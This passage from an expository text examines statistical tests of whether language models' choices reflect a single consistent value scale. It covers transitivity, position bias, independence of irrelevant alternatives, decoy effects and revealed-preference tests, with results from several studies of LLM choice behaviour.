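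Because a coin flip is a weak baseline, a Bradley-Terry null is more useful for testing whether the choices come from one value scale. The researcher fits scores to the real answers, then simulates 20 answers for each pair using the fitted probability instead of 50%. If the number of cycles in the real answers falls within the simulated range, noise around one scale is enough to explain them. If it is far higher, the model's choices are less consistent than noise around one scale would make them.

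A weakness of this null is that real cycles distort the fit. Suppose life, money and kayak form a cycle in which each beats the next 80% of the time. The fit gives all three equal scores, and the null then predicts a cycle in 14% of simulations, so finding one looks unremarkable. But if the scores really were equal, the chance of all three pairs splitting at least 16 to 4 in the same direction around the cycle would be about four in ten million. A good test should therefore consider the size of the majorities as well as the number of cycles.

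Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is always as likely as its reverse, whatever the scores. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and we draw a single answer for each pair. The chance of the first cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.059, or 3.8%, and the chance of the reverse cycle is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.941, also 3.8%. If single answers keep producing cycles in one direction much more often than the other, Bradley-Terry noise is not the explanation.

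### Why human studies needed a statistical model

Psychologists ran into these problems decades earlier. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) used gambles such as these:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

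Neighboring gambles differ by only four percentage points in the chance of winning, so a person might ignore the odds and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between A and E is hard to miss, so the same person might choose E over A. Tversky reported that some people chose in roughly this way, so their choices formed a cycle.

A cycle rate can be misleading when a chooser follows a local heuristic. Suppose five gambles, A to E, are listed in order of prize, with larger prizes having worse odds. A chooser takes the larger prize between neighbors and the better odds otherwise. Three of the ten triples (ABC, BCD and CDE) are cycles. That 30% rate is slightly higher than the 25% expected from coin flips, although the chooser always makes the same choice from a given pair. With 500 gambles, only the 498 triples of consecutive gambles form cycles, out of 20.7 million triples, or about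 0.002%. A random sample of triples would almost certainly miss them, and the chooser would look transitive. To find these cycles, researchers have to deliberately sample triples of close options.

People also change their answers when they see the same gambles again. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, point out that transitivity describes fixed preferences, while experiments produce choice frequencies. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that inferring a preference whenever one option is chosen more than half the time can give the wrong result. A person whose ranking is ABC a third of the time, BCA a third of the time and CAB a third of the time will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These majority choices form a cycle,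 although the person's preferences are transitive at every moment. So researchers first have to specify which choice probabilities a transitive chooser could have, and then test whether the data fit them.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Write P_AB for the probability of choosing A over B. Suppose that P_AB and P_BC are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that

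P_AC ≥ 1/2,

and strong stochastic transitivity requires that

P_AC ≥ the larger of P_AB and P_BC.

Weak transitivity requires the majority choices between pairs of options to fit a single ranking. Strong transitivity also requires that, if A ranks above B and B above C, the model chooses A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C.

The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form, and therefore the weak form. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. Neither of these is negative, so the gap between A and C is at least as large as either, and a larger gap always means a higher choice probability. The same argument covers a Thurstonian model in which every option has the same variance.

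It does not cover a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which is the kind that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then

P_AB = Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 0.1²)) = Φ(7.07) ≈ 1.00

P_BC = Φ(1 / √(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.10) ≈ 0.54

P_AC = Φ(2 / √(0.1² + 10²)) = Φ(0.20) ≈ 0.58

All three probabilities are above 1/2, so the weak form holds. The strong form requires P_AC to be about 1.00, but it is only 0.58. The values of A and B hardly vary, so A beats B nearly every time even though the gap between their means is modest. The value of C varies so much that almost any comparison with it is close to even. For example, C could be "You receive ownership of a popular domain name", which might be worth very little or a fortune depending on which domain is meant. One scale produced all three probabilities, so a violation of the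 strong form rules out Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance Thurstonian model, but not a Thurstonian scale with unequal variances.

Such a scale must still satisfy a condition between the two, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires P_AC to be at least the smaller of P_AB and P_BC. Here 0.58 is above 0.54, so the condition holds. It holds for any choice of means and variances, because the standard deviation of the difference between A and C cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the differences for the other two pairs. The earlier example of 80%, 80% and 70% for the life, the money and the kayak breaks this condition, so no choice of variances could explain it.

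A chooser who switches between complete rankings, like the person with three moods, obeys a different rule, the triangle inequality:

P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1.

The rule holds because any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The table shows which conditions each kind of chooser has to satisfy.

| How the choices arise | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
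| Bradley-Terry scale | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Thurstonian scale, equal variances | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Thurstonian scale, unequal variances | holds | holds | can fail | holds |
| Switching between several rankings | can fail | can fail | can fail | holds |
| One ranking, with errors on up to half the answers | holds | can fail | can fail | can fail |

### Cycle rates in Utility Engineering

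Mazeika and colleagues put the cycle rate of the largest models below 1%, but they also give a "log probability of cycles" of −0.484 for their random chooser and −1.61 for GPT-4o. They don't state the base of the logarithm beside these figures, but their plot of cycle rates against MMLU scores has an axis labeled log10. If these figures also use base 10, the random chooser produced cycles in about 33% of triples and GPT-4o in about 2.5%. Natural logarithms would give 62% and 20%, but no method of counting cycles would give a random chooser a rate of 62%.

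GPT-4o's rate is two and a half times the 1% in the headline claim. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models the paper compares, so the claim should apply to it. The last mark on the plot's axis is −2.0, which is 1%, so a model below 1% would have to lie beyond that mark. Some of the largest models may be below 1%, but "a few percent or less" is a safer summary.

The 33% is also strange, because random answers should give 25%. Ties don't obviously explain the difference. With 20 answers per pair, random answers would give about 14% if tied pairs never counted towards a cycle, and about 40% if a tie could count in either direction. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers limitations in the 2025 conference version and robustness checks in the earlier version by Mazeika and colleagues. The absolute rates are hard to interpret without knowing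 how they were calculated.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled the triples at random "from the preference graph", the network of pairs that the model compared. If that graph contains only the adaptively chosen pairs, the triples consist mostly of options close in value, where noise produces the most cycles, and 2.5% would overstate the rate among all triples.

The trend in cycle rates across models is better established than the rates themselves. The logarithm of the cycle rate correlates with MMLU scores at −0.787, so more capable models clearly produce fewer cycles. But noisier answers from small models could also explain this trend. A Bradley-Terry null for each model would show whether large models have more consistent preferences or just less noisy answers.

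### Llama models choosing between gambles

Song and colleagues gave Tversky's test to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to follow requests. The models chose between gambles from five sets of five, three from Tversky's experiments and two from a 2014 study of people. Each pair appeared in both orders, with ten random seeds, and with the odds and prize written in six formats. The ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

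Song and colleagues tested two accounts of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture model in which the chooser draws a complete ranking at random for each answer. They compared each account with an unconstrained model, which allows any choice probabilities, by computing a Bayes factor. This is the probability of the data under the account divided by the probability of the data under the unconstrained model. They treated a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for the account, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

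Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were below 0.316. Ten of these counted against the mixture model and one against weak transitivity. Seven of the 11 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none came from a base model. Six occurred in the format with odds as percentages and a dollar sign before the prize, so formatting could affect the result even when the gambles stayed the same. The mixture model was the best account in most cases.

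A model with no preferences would also do well on these tests, so the results are weaker support for transitivity than they seem. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that answers by position or at random picks each option about half the time. When every probability is 50%, the left side of the triangle inequality is 0.5, far below the limit of 1. The mixture model therefore passes easily, with a Bayes factor close to the maximum.

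That maximum is high because the mixture model is restrictive. Song and colleagues note that, for five options, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy it, compared with 12% for weak transitivity. If every set is equally likely beforehand, data that clearly satisfy the mixture model can raise its Bayes factor to about 20, while the limit for weak transitivity is about 8. For even splits, weak transitivity gets a Bayes factor of about 1, which is inconclusive. The mixture model would therefore also come out ahead if a language model chose at random. This may be why base models never failed. Ruling it out would require knowing how far the models' choice probabilities were from 50%.

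### Ranking moral violations

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. They avoided sampling noise by reading the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models. Each situation broke one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For example, a boy throwing rocks at cows breaks physical care, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product breaks loyalty.

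There were six blocks of seven situations, from the most to the least severe according to human ratings. Each block had 21 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders. Wasson and colleagues analyzed the orders separately, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They tested each set against three models of transitive choice:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking such that the model favors the higher-ranked option with a probability of at least 50% on every pair. This is weak stochastic transitivity.
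- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 90% on every pair.
- The general random utility model is the mixture of rankings again. For seven options, the triangle inequalities are necessary but no longer sufficient, so a program checked whether any weighted mix of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities.

| Model | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
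|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' rankings are mostly weak or unstable. But 36 of the 60 sets pass the test for weak utility, far more than chance would produce. Random choices would pass on 0.24% of sets, so probably on none of the 60. The test is also strict, because one inconsistent triple out of 35 makes a set fail, even if the deciding probability is 49.9%.

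Failing the general random utility model would seem more serious. Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian scales both satisfy it, so none of the 47 sets that failed could have come exactly from either scale. However, a model that is nearly certain of its choices can fail because of a small deviation. Suppose it chooses A over B and B over C with a probability of 99%, and A over C with a probability of 97%. The sum in the triangle inequality is 1.01, just over the limit of 1, so the set fails even though the model follows its ranking almost perfectly. This probably explains why some sets passed the high certainty model and failed this one. Counts of passes and failures don't show how far each set was from passing, so the 47 failures could include both trivial and serious ones.

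Severity made no clear difference. Out of ten sets per block, the number that satisfied the weak utility model was 7, 2, 6, 8, 8 and 5, from the most severe block to the least. In the second block, which had the fewest, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 both failed in both orders, and each time the only inconsistent triple was the same: a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and the general who wouldn't buy American products. With 35 triples to choose from, two models are unlikely to fail on the same one by accident. The contradiction looks real and dependent on the content of the situations, although the margins behind it could be small.

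Presentation order mattered much more than severity. Swapping the two situations changed the ranking, or the inconsistent triples, in 26 of 30 cases, and changed whether the set satisfied the weak utility model in 8 of 30. In its fourth block, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and as the second mildest in the other. A strong tendency to choose by position may explain this. A model that always answered "1" would reverse all its choices when the order changed, which would reverse its ranking.

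When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, four of the five models satisfied both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, and all four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. They call this an artifact of aggregation, since most of the individual sets had failed the general random utility model. They also write that the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of the individual rankings, but GPT-5.2's average ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block. So averaging may have recovered a ranking GPT-5.2 already had.

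These results come from answers the models gave without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more consistent. The situations also differed in severity within each block, so a ranking of situations isn't necessarily a ranking of principles. This doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, which only check whether seven particular situations can be put in order.

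### What a pass establishes

If a model compares every pair in a set and its majority choices contain no cycle, an ordinal scale can reproduce those choices. The strength of this evidence depends on the set. Random choices among three options contain no cycle 75% of the time, but random choices among seven almost always contain one. Options that differ only in amount, such as three sums of money, are easy to order with the rule "more is better". Triples that mix types, such as a life, a sum of money and a kayak, are a harder test, especially when the model's preferences among them are weak.

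Weak transitivity doesn't constrain distances, because probabilities of 51%, 51% and 51% satisfy it, and so do 80%, 80% and 94%. The moderate and strong forms do constrain distances, so satisfying them over many triples with different probabilities would be better evidence that distances add up as they should on one scale.

A language model can also pass a transitivity test because of the order in which the options are listed. Suppose a researcher lists A before B, B before C and A before C, and the model always picks the first option. Its choices are transitive, but the ranking comes from the researcher's ordering. Asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers removes this ranking, but the choices then split evenly, which satisfies the mixture model without showing any preference.

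Wasson and colleagues describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, since a process with no moral content could also produce an ordering. Transitivity is likewise necessary but not sufficient for a shared value scale. Tversky's gambles show that some local heuristics produce cycles, which the tests can detect if they include enough close options. But a model that put lives before money, money before possessions, and larger amounts before smaller ones would never produce a cycle, so it would pass every test of weak transitivity without computing how much a life or a kayak is worth.

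## Changing the order and the number of options

A model can rank options consistently without scoring them, so a harder test changes something that should not affect their value, such as their order in the question or the presence of a third option. If the choices come from one scale, each option should keep its score. Comparing scores within a single question cannot test this, because the rule that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities is already a random utility model.

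### Utilities that come for free

Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. If u_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a language model picks token i with probability

P(i) = e^(u_i/T) / Σ_j e^(u_j/T),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Now imagine a chooser that gives each token a total value of u_i + T × ε_i, where ε_i is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and picks the token with the highest total. For any particular draw ε_i, the chance that token i beats one rival has a simple formula. Multiplying these chances over all the rivals, and then averaging over the possible draws of ε_i, gives

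1 / Σ_j e^((u_j − u_i)/T),

which equals P(i). The language model and the imaginary chooser therefore behave identically.

A model's token scores can be treated as utilities for any question. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a higher utility than "Lyon", though nobody would call that a preference. Within one question, the arithmetic also prevents the scores from forming a cycle and the odds between two tokens from depending on a third.

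Evidence for a single value scale has to come from comparing answers to different questions. If a model's choices come from one scale, the gap in value between a life saved and $5,000 should stay the same when the question lists the money first or adds a kayak as option C.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

Changing the order of the options often changes a model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It stopped when they raised the money to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000. When the models had no firm preference between two options, GPT-4o mostly leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

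Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to name a letter. As evidence, they show that fitted scales predict held-out choices better when the fitting data average both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split. Critics reply that position often influences the answer more than the options do, so the preferences may be weak or the product of some other habit.

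The better fit does not settle the dispute, because the fit would also improve if a model had a habit of adding a fixed bonus to option A in every question. Averaging both orders would remove most of that bonus too. A habit would push the log-odds towards "A" by the same amount however far apart the options are in value, while a way of expressing indifference would push them only when the options are nearly equal.

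Buchanan and Foster had models choose between two investment portfolios, giving the expected return of each and its standard deviation, which measures risk. They asked every question in both orders. For seven models with public weights, they counted how often the model picked the same position both times, which meant that position had decided the choice. This happened in none of 1,260 cases where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of trade-offs, where the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and in 42% of near-ties, which they built from portfolios with equal utility under a fitted utility function.

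So position did not override a clear preference. But a constant bias toward one position would produce the same pattern, because it would reverse weak preferences and leave strong ones unchanged. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, the average gap in log-odds was 6.1 when one portfolio was better in both respects, 4.2 for trade-offs and 1.8 for near-ties. The 14% also matters for the critics' side. Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show the bias only when the portfolios are identical, so it has no economic consequence, but their appendix shows that position decided one trade-off in seven.

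Their questions that offered the same portfolio twice are more informative, because a model has no reason to prefer either copy and any push toward one comes from its position alone. The table compares this push with the average push when the portfolios differed. Both are in log-odds, where a push of 1.9 turns an even choice into 87% against 13%. The second column gives a lower bound on the size of the push, derived from the published scores, but not its direction. In the third column, positive values favor the first option.

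| Model | Push, identical portfolios | Average push, different portfolios | Trade-offs decided by position | Near-ties decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 10 | −0.57 | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.38 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 0.30 | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.38 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.59 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.72 | 18% | 27% |
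| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.17 | 14% | 38% |

In five of the seven models, the push was at least three times stronger between identical portfolios than in ordinary questions. Some averages may be low because pushes in opposite directions cancel, but Qwen 3 14B leaned towards the first option across the whole range of portfolios. A constant habit cannot explain a push of 1.4 in ordinary questions and 7.7 between identical portfolios. This favors Mazeika and colleagues' explanation.

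It favors them only up to a point, though. When Buchanan and Foster sorted questions about different portfolios into three groups by difficulty, Qwen 3 14B's average push varied by only about 0.6 between groups, so it did not climb towards 7.7 as the choices became closer. The model may detect that two descriptions match and then default to a letter, which is different from valuing a car and $3,000 equally. For Llama 3.1 70B, the push varied by only 0.07 around an average of 0.56, which looks like a habit. The right explanation probably differs between models.

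Dividing the effect of an option's position by the weight a model puts on returns gives roughly what position is worth in percentage points of expected return. In questions where returns ranged from 2% to 18%, position was worth about 0.4 points for Gemma 4, 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B, and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning before answering made position bias worse in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value of position rose from 4.5 points to about 14, and Qwen 3 8B switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second.

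Those four models are small, but position also affects larger ones. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had models shop for products in sets of three. Listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 37 for DeepSeek R1. The 16-point effect for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance by 74 to 98 points in all six models, so position mattered much less than a visible difference in quality.

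### Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry model

A position term, like the β that Wang and colleagues fitted, can remove a position bias that is the same in every comparison. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the same term, b, in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that grade other models' answers. The term raises the log-odds of whichever option comes first. They show that averaging the choice probabilities from the two orders does not give the same correction.

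Suppose b is 2 and that, if position had no effect, the model would choose the life over the $5,000 in 80% of trials and the $5,000 over the kayak in 80%. Each gap in value is then 1.386. In both pairs, the model chooses the better option 97% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, which averages 66%. The gap between the life and the kayak is 2.773, so the percentages are 99% and 68%, which average 84%. A Bradley-Terry model that reproduces the two 66% averages predicts 79% for the life over the kayak, which is five points too low even though the options lie exactly on one scale.

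Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the problem. In the example, the log-odds for neighboring options are 3.386 in one order and −0.614 in the other, and their average is the true gap of 1.386. Buchanan and Foster use this correction. It needs exact probabilities. With sampled answers, ten identical answers out of ten give infinite log-odds, so it is better to include b in the fit. Averaging probabilities distorts the distances between options but never reverses the order of two options, so it does little harm to a measure such as held-out accuracy.

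The choice of questions also determines what the position term b includes. Cai and colleagues prove that a researcher can estimate b without showing any pair in both orders, as long as the comparisons form a suitable loop, such as any three options compared with each other. Suppose the life always comes before the money, the money before the kayak, and the life before the kayak. If all three lie on one scale, each log-odds is the true gap plus b, so adding the first two and subtracting the third gives b. The same difference is also used to check whether the distances add up on one scale, so with only one order per pair, a failure of the scale would look like a position bias. Showing each pair in both orders makes it possible to distinguish the two.

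### What a new option may and may not change

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. If the model chooses the life 4 times as often as the money, the ratio should still be 4 to 1 after a kayak is added as a third option. The condition follows from Luce's choice axiom, which gives each option a strength v and sets the probability of choosing it to v divided by the sum of the strengths of all the options offered. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case, with v = e^θ.

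A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing any of the existing ones. If the model picks the money 20% of the time from a menu of two, it should pick it at most 20% of the time when a third option is added.

The standard counterexample to independence comes from the economist Gerard Debreu and is now usually told with buses. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, so both have the same strength. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color, Luce's axiom implies that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time, and so drive less often. A sensible commuter would still drive half the time and split the remaining trips evenly between the buses. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates independence.

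The sensible commuter can still have a single scale. Suppose the car and the buses are equally good on average, and the value of each varies from day to day with a normal distribution and the same variance. Whatever makes the red bus worse today, such as rain at the bus stop, also makes the blue bus worse. If ρ is the correlation between the values of the two buses, and the car's value varies independently, the probability of choosing the car is

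1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

This probability is 33% with no correlation, 45% with a correlation of 0.9, and 50% with perfect correlation. So one scale with correlated noise can violate independence. If a language model's odds shift when a question adds a second, slightly different kayak, that doesn't show that the model lacks a scale.

Correlated noise cannot explain every effect of adding an option. If the options' values vary in any way that does not depend on the menu, adding option C changes the choice only when C has the highest value. Neither A nor B can become more likely to be chosen, so regularity holds, and their combined loss equals C's share. A single value scale can therefore explain a shift in the odds between A and B after a near-copy of one of them is added. It cannot explain a rise in either option's probability, or a shift of several percentage points after adding an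 option that the model almost never picks.

### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran six diagnostics on twelve models. Seven had public weights, and the other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The options came from a grid of 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Every model answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Each diagnostic has a perfect score of 1.

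| Diagnostic | What it checks | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model puts its probability on the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk wins | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Changing a portfolio gradually from worse to better than another passes through a tie | 1.000 for all |
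| Transitivity | Pairwise choices among three portfolios contain no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

They also fitted a utility function to choices between pairs. A portfolio's utility is its expected return minus β times its risk, measured as the squared return plus the squared standard deviation. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. For example, suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. The 8% portfolio has the higher utility under Qwen 3 8B's fitted function, and the 5% portfolio has the higher utility under Ministral 3 8B's. For the seven open models, the function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the gaps between letter scores.

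The models therefore appeared to choose as standard choice theory predicts until the menu grew. The independence score is 2 / (1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in log-odds between the original two portfolios. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 implies an average change of at least 2.7, enough to turn an even choice into 94% against 6%. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 implies a change of only about 0.16. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their strength does not, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is nearly indifferent. For example, a change of 2.7 would move a 99.99% preference only to about 99.85%.

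Correlated noise is unlikely to explain the large shifts, because the added portfolio was worse than both others and models rarely choose such options. The evidence that the ordering survives is weaker than it seems, because the tests of monotonicity and transitivity used only pairs, and the independence score does not record whether the favorite changed when the third portfolio was added. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude are probably too low, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the models' choice probabilities from repeated answers. If a model chooses an option 90% of the time and a researcher collects 50 answers for each menu, sampling error alone could lower the score to about 0.75.

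Strong preferences also lower a model's independence score. Gemma 4 had the steepest utility function of the twelve models and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the shallowest function and the highest score. Buchanan and Foster instead suggest a link between independence and position bias, since Gemma 4 did badly on both. That link has clear exceptions. Gemma 2 9B treated identical portfolios almost equally but scored 0.327 on independence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity but 0.802 on independence.

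Their training experiments support the link with strength. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, with the same β but different steepness. The independence score was 0.948 at a steepness of 1, 0.857 at 2 and 0.496 at 4. An earlier version of the training taught the model mainly to reproduce the right gap between two portfolios. The target function explained more than 99% of the variation, yet the independence scores were only 0.587 and 0.355 for the two values of β they tried. Adding training terms that penalized menu effects raised the scores to 0.800 and 0.948. A model can therefore follow one utility function in every pair without applying it to a menu of three, so good results on pairs are weak evidence about larger menus.

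### Adding options to Jev

A test from October 2026 distinguishes near-copies from options that nobody picks. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses and froze their analysis code before collecting data, and made 299,463 calls. The task was to label texts, such as customer messages to a bank, by intent or topic. Because the task has correct answers and doesn't test preferences, the results are evidence about how a model handles lists of options, not about what it values.

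For each text, they measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, and added a third label. They averaged over option orders. Because Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, they also repeated each measurement so they could subtract the noise.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label tested the bus example. Before the addition, Jev gave the correct label 65.6% on average. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49%, while a chooser who treats the paraphrase as a perfect copy would stay at 65.6%. After the addition, Jev gave the correct label 64.0%. The paraphrase received 12.4% and the original wrong label kept about 23.6%, whereas two perfect copies would have split their combined share evenly. Jev treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute, a pattern that a single scale with imperfectly correlated noise would also produce.

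Correlated noise cannot explain the effect of adding an irrelevant label. When Rajput and colleagues added a news topic to the labels for customer messages, it received at most 0.1% of the probability, but the log-odds between the other two labels typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.23. A shift of 0.2 turns an even split into 55% against 45%, or a 10% probability into 12%. Because the new label took so little probability, one of the two original labels must have gained. Rajput and colleagues leave a formal test of regularity for future work, but these figures already imply that Jev violates it on many texts.

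The shift grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, it was 0.26 with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Jev's top answer changed much less often. Adding one label that was not a paraphrase changed it for 5 to 6% of the banking messages, and adding a paraphrase changed it for 15%. Buchanan and Foster reached a similar conclusion about portfolios, but here the researchers counted the changes.

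Asking a separate yes/no question about each label made the scores almost independent of the menu, with shifts below 0.02, but choosing the label with the highest score was 8.7 percentage points less accurate. Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores each option independently by design, nearly satisfied Luce's axiom, but its accuracy fell faster than Jev's as the list grew. So a system that scores each option alone can behave close to how a single scale should, but comparing the options with each other gives better answers on this task. If the same is true more widely, training for accuracy may push models away from fixed scores.

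### Removing an answer and adding a decoy

Removing an option had a similar effect in older models. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes work from 2022 that put World Values Survey questions to Google's LaMDA and PaLM. One question was how important family is in your life. With "not at all important" among the answers, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, these could become 75% and 15%, even though the removed answer had very little probability.

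Johnson presents this as a failure of independence, and the odds do fall from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1, but it is also a failure of regularity. Removing an option redistributes its share among the others, so no remaining answer's share should fall, yet the share for "very important" fell by nine points. No set of fixed values could produce that drop, even with correlated noise. These figures are from one example, not an average, and the models are long out of use.

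The standard way to provoke violations of regularity in people is to add a decoy. In the attraction effect, the decoy is worse than one option in every respect but better than the other in some respect. If someone is choosing between a light, expensive kayak and a heavy, cheap one, adding a kayak that is slightly heavier and more expensive than the light one can make them more likely to choose the light one. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes one of the original two look like a middle choice, and people choose that option more often.

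A rule that gives options no overall value can still produce the attraction effect. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) analyzes a rule that ranks the options on each attribute and combines the ranks. In a simplified version, an option scores one point for each rival it beats on each attribute. The light and the cheap kayak start with one point each. With the decoy added, the light kayak scores three points, two on weight and one on price, while the cheap kayak scores two, both on price. The paper proves that its rule cannot produce the compromise effect, because a middle option never ranks high enough on any attribute. If a model showed the attraction effect but not the compromise effect, that would therefore suggest it compares ranks.

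Researchers have begun to run decoy tests on language models. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives both kinds to models that imitate particular people. It uses newly invented products, since decoy experiments are common in textbooks and a model could otherwise reproduce the human result from memory. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) compares how often a model picks option A with and without a third option. Position could affect this comparison, since the third option also adds a new letter and a new last place in the list. Showing all six orders of the three options, as Rajput and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

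Their test adds a label similar to the wrong answer, which is close to a decoy for the attraction effect. If Jev behaved like a shopper drawn to the better of two similar products, the wrong answer would have gained. Instead it lost, with the log-odds moving 0.10 towards the correct label. The similar label mostly took probability from the option it resembled, as the blue bus takes riders from the red bus.

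A violation of regularity rules out fixed values, but not a scale whose values change with the menu. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural model of choice, represents an option's utility as a base value plus an adjustment for each other option on the menu, each pair of other options, and each larger group. A similar option lowers the utility, and two extreme options together raise the utility of the option between them. With adjustments for groups of every size, DeepHalo can reproduce any choices. The claim that a language model has a menu-dependent scale is therefore testable only if a researcher limits the adjustments, for example to single options, and then predicts choices from menus not used in the fit.

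### Budget menus

In another test from economics, the chooser divides a budget between goods, and changes in prices and income vary the menu of affordable bundles. Someone who buys one bundle when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that these preferences not contradict each other. By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

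Suppose a model has $20 and buys 4 apples and 8 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2. When the prices swap, it buys 8 apples and 4 pears. Each time it spends $20 when the other bundle would have cost $16. The model therefore reveals a preference for the first bundle in one purchase and for the second bundle in the other, which violates GARP. The cost-efficiency index measures the severity of the violation as the largest fraction of the budget that a researcher can count as available without creating a contradiction, here 16/20, or 0.8. A model that satisfies GARP scores 1.

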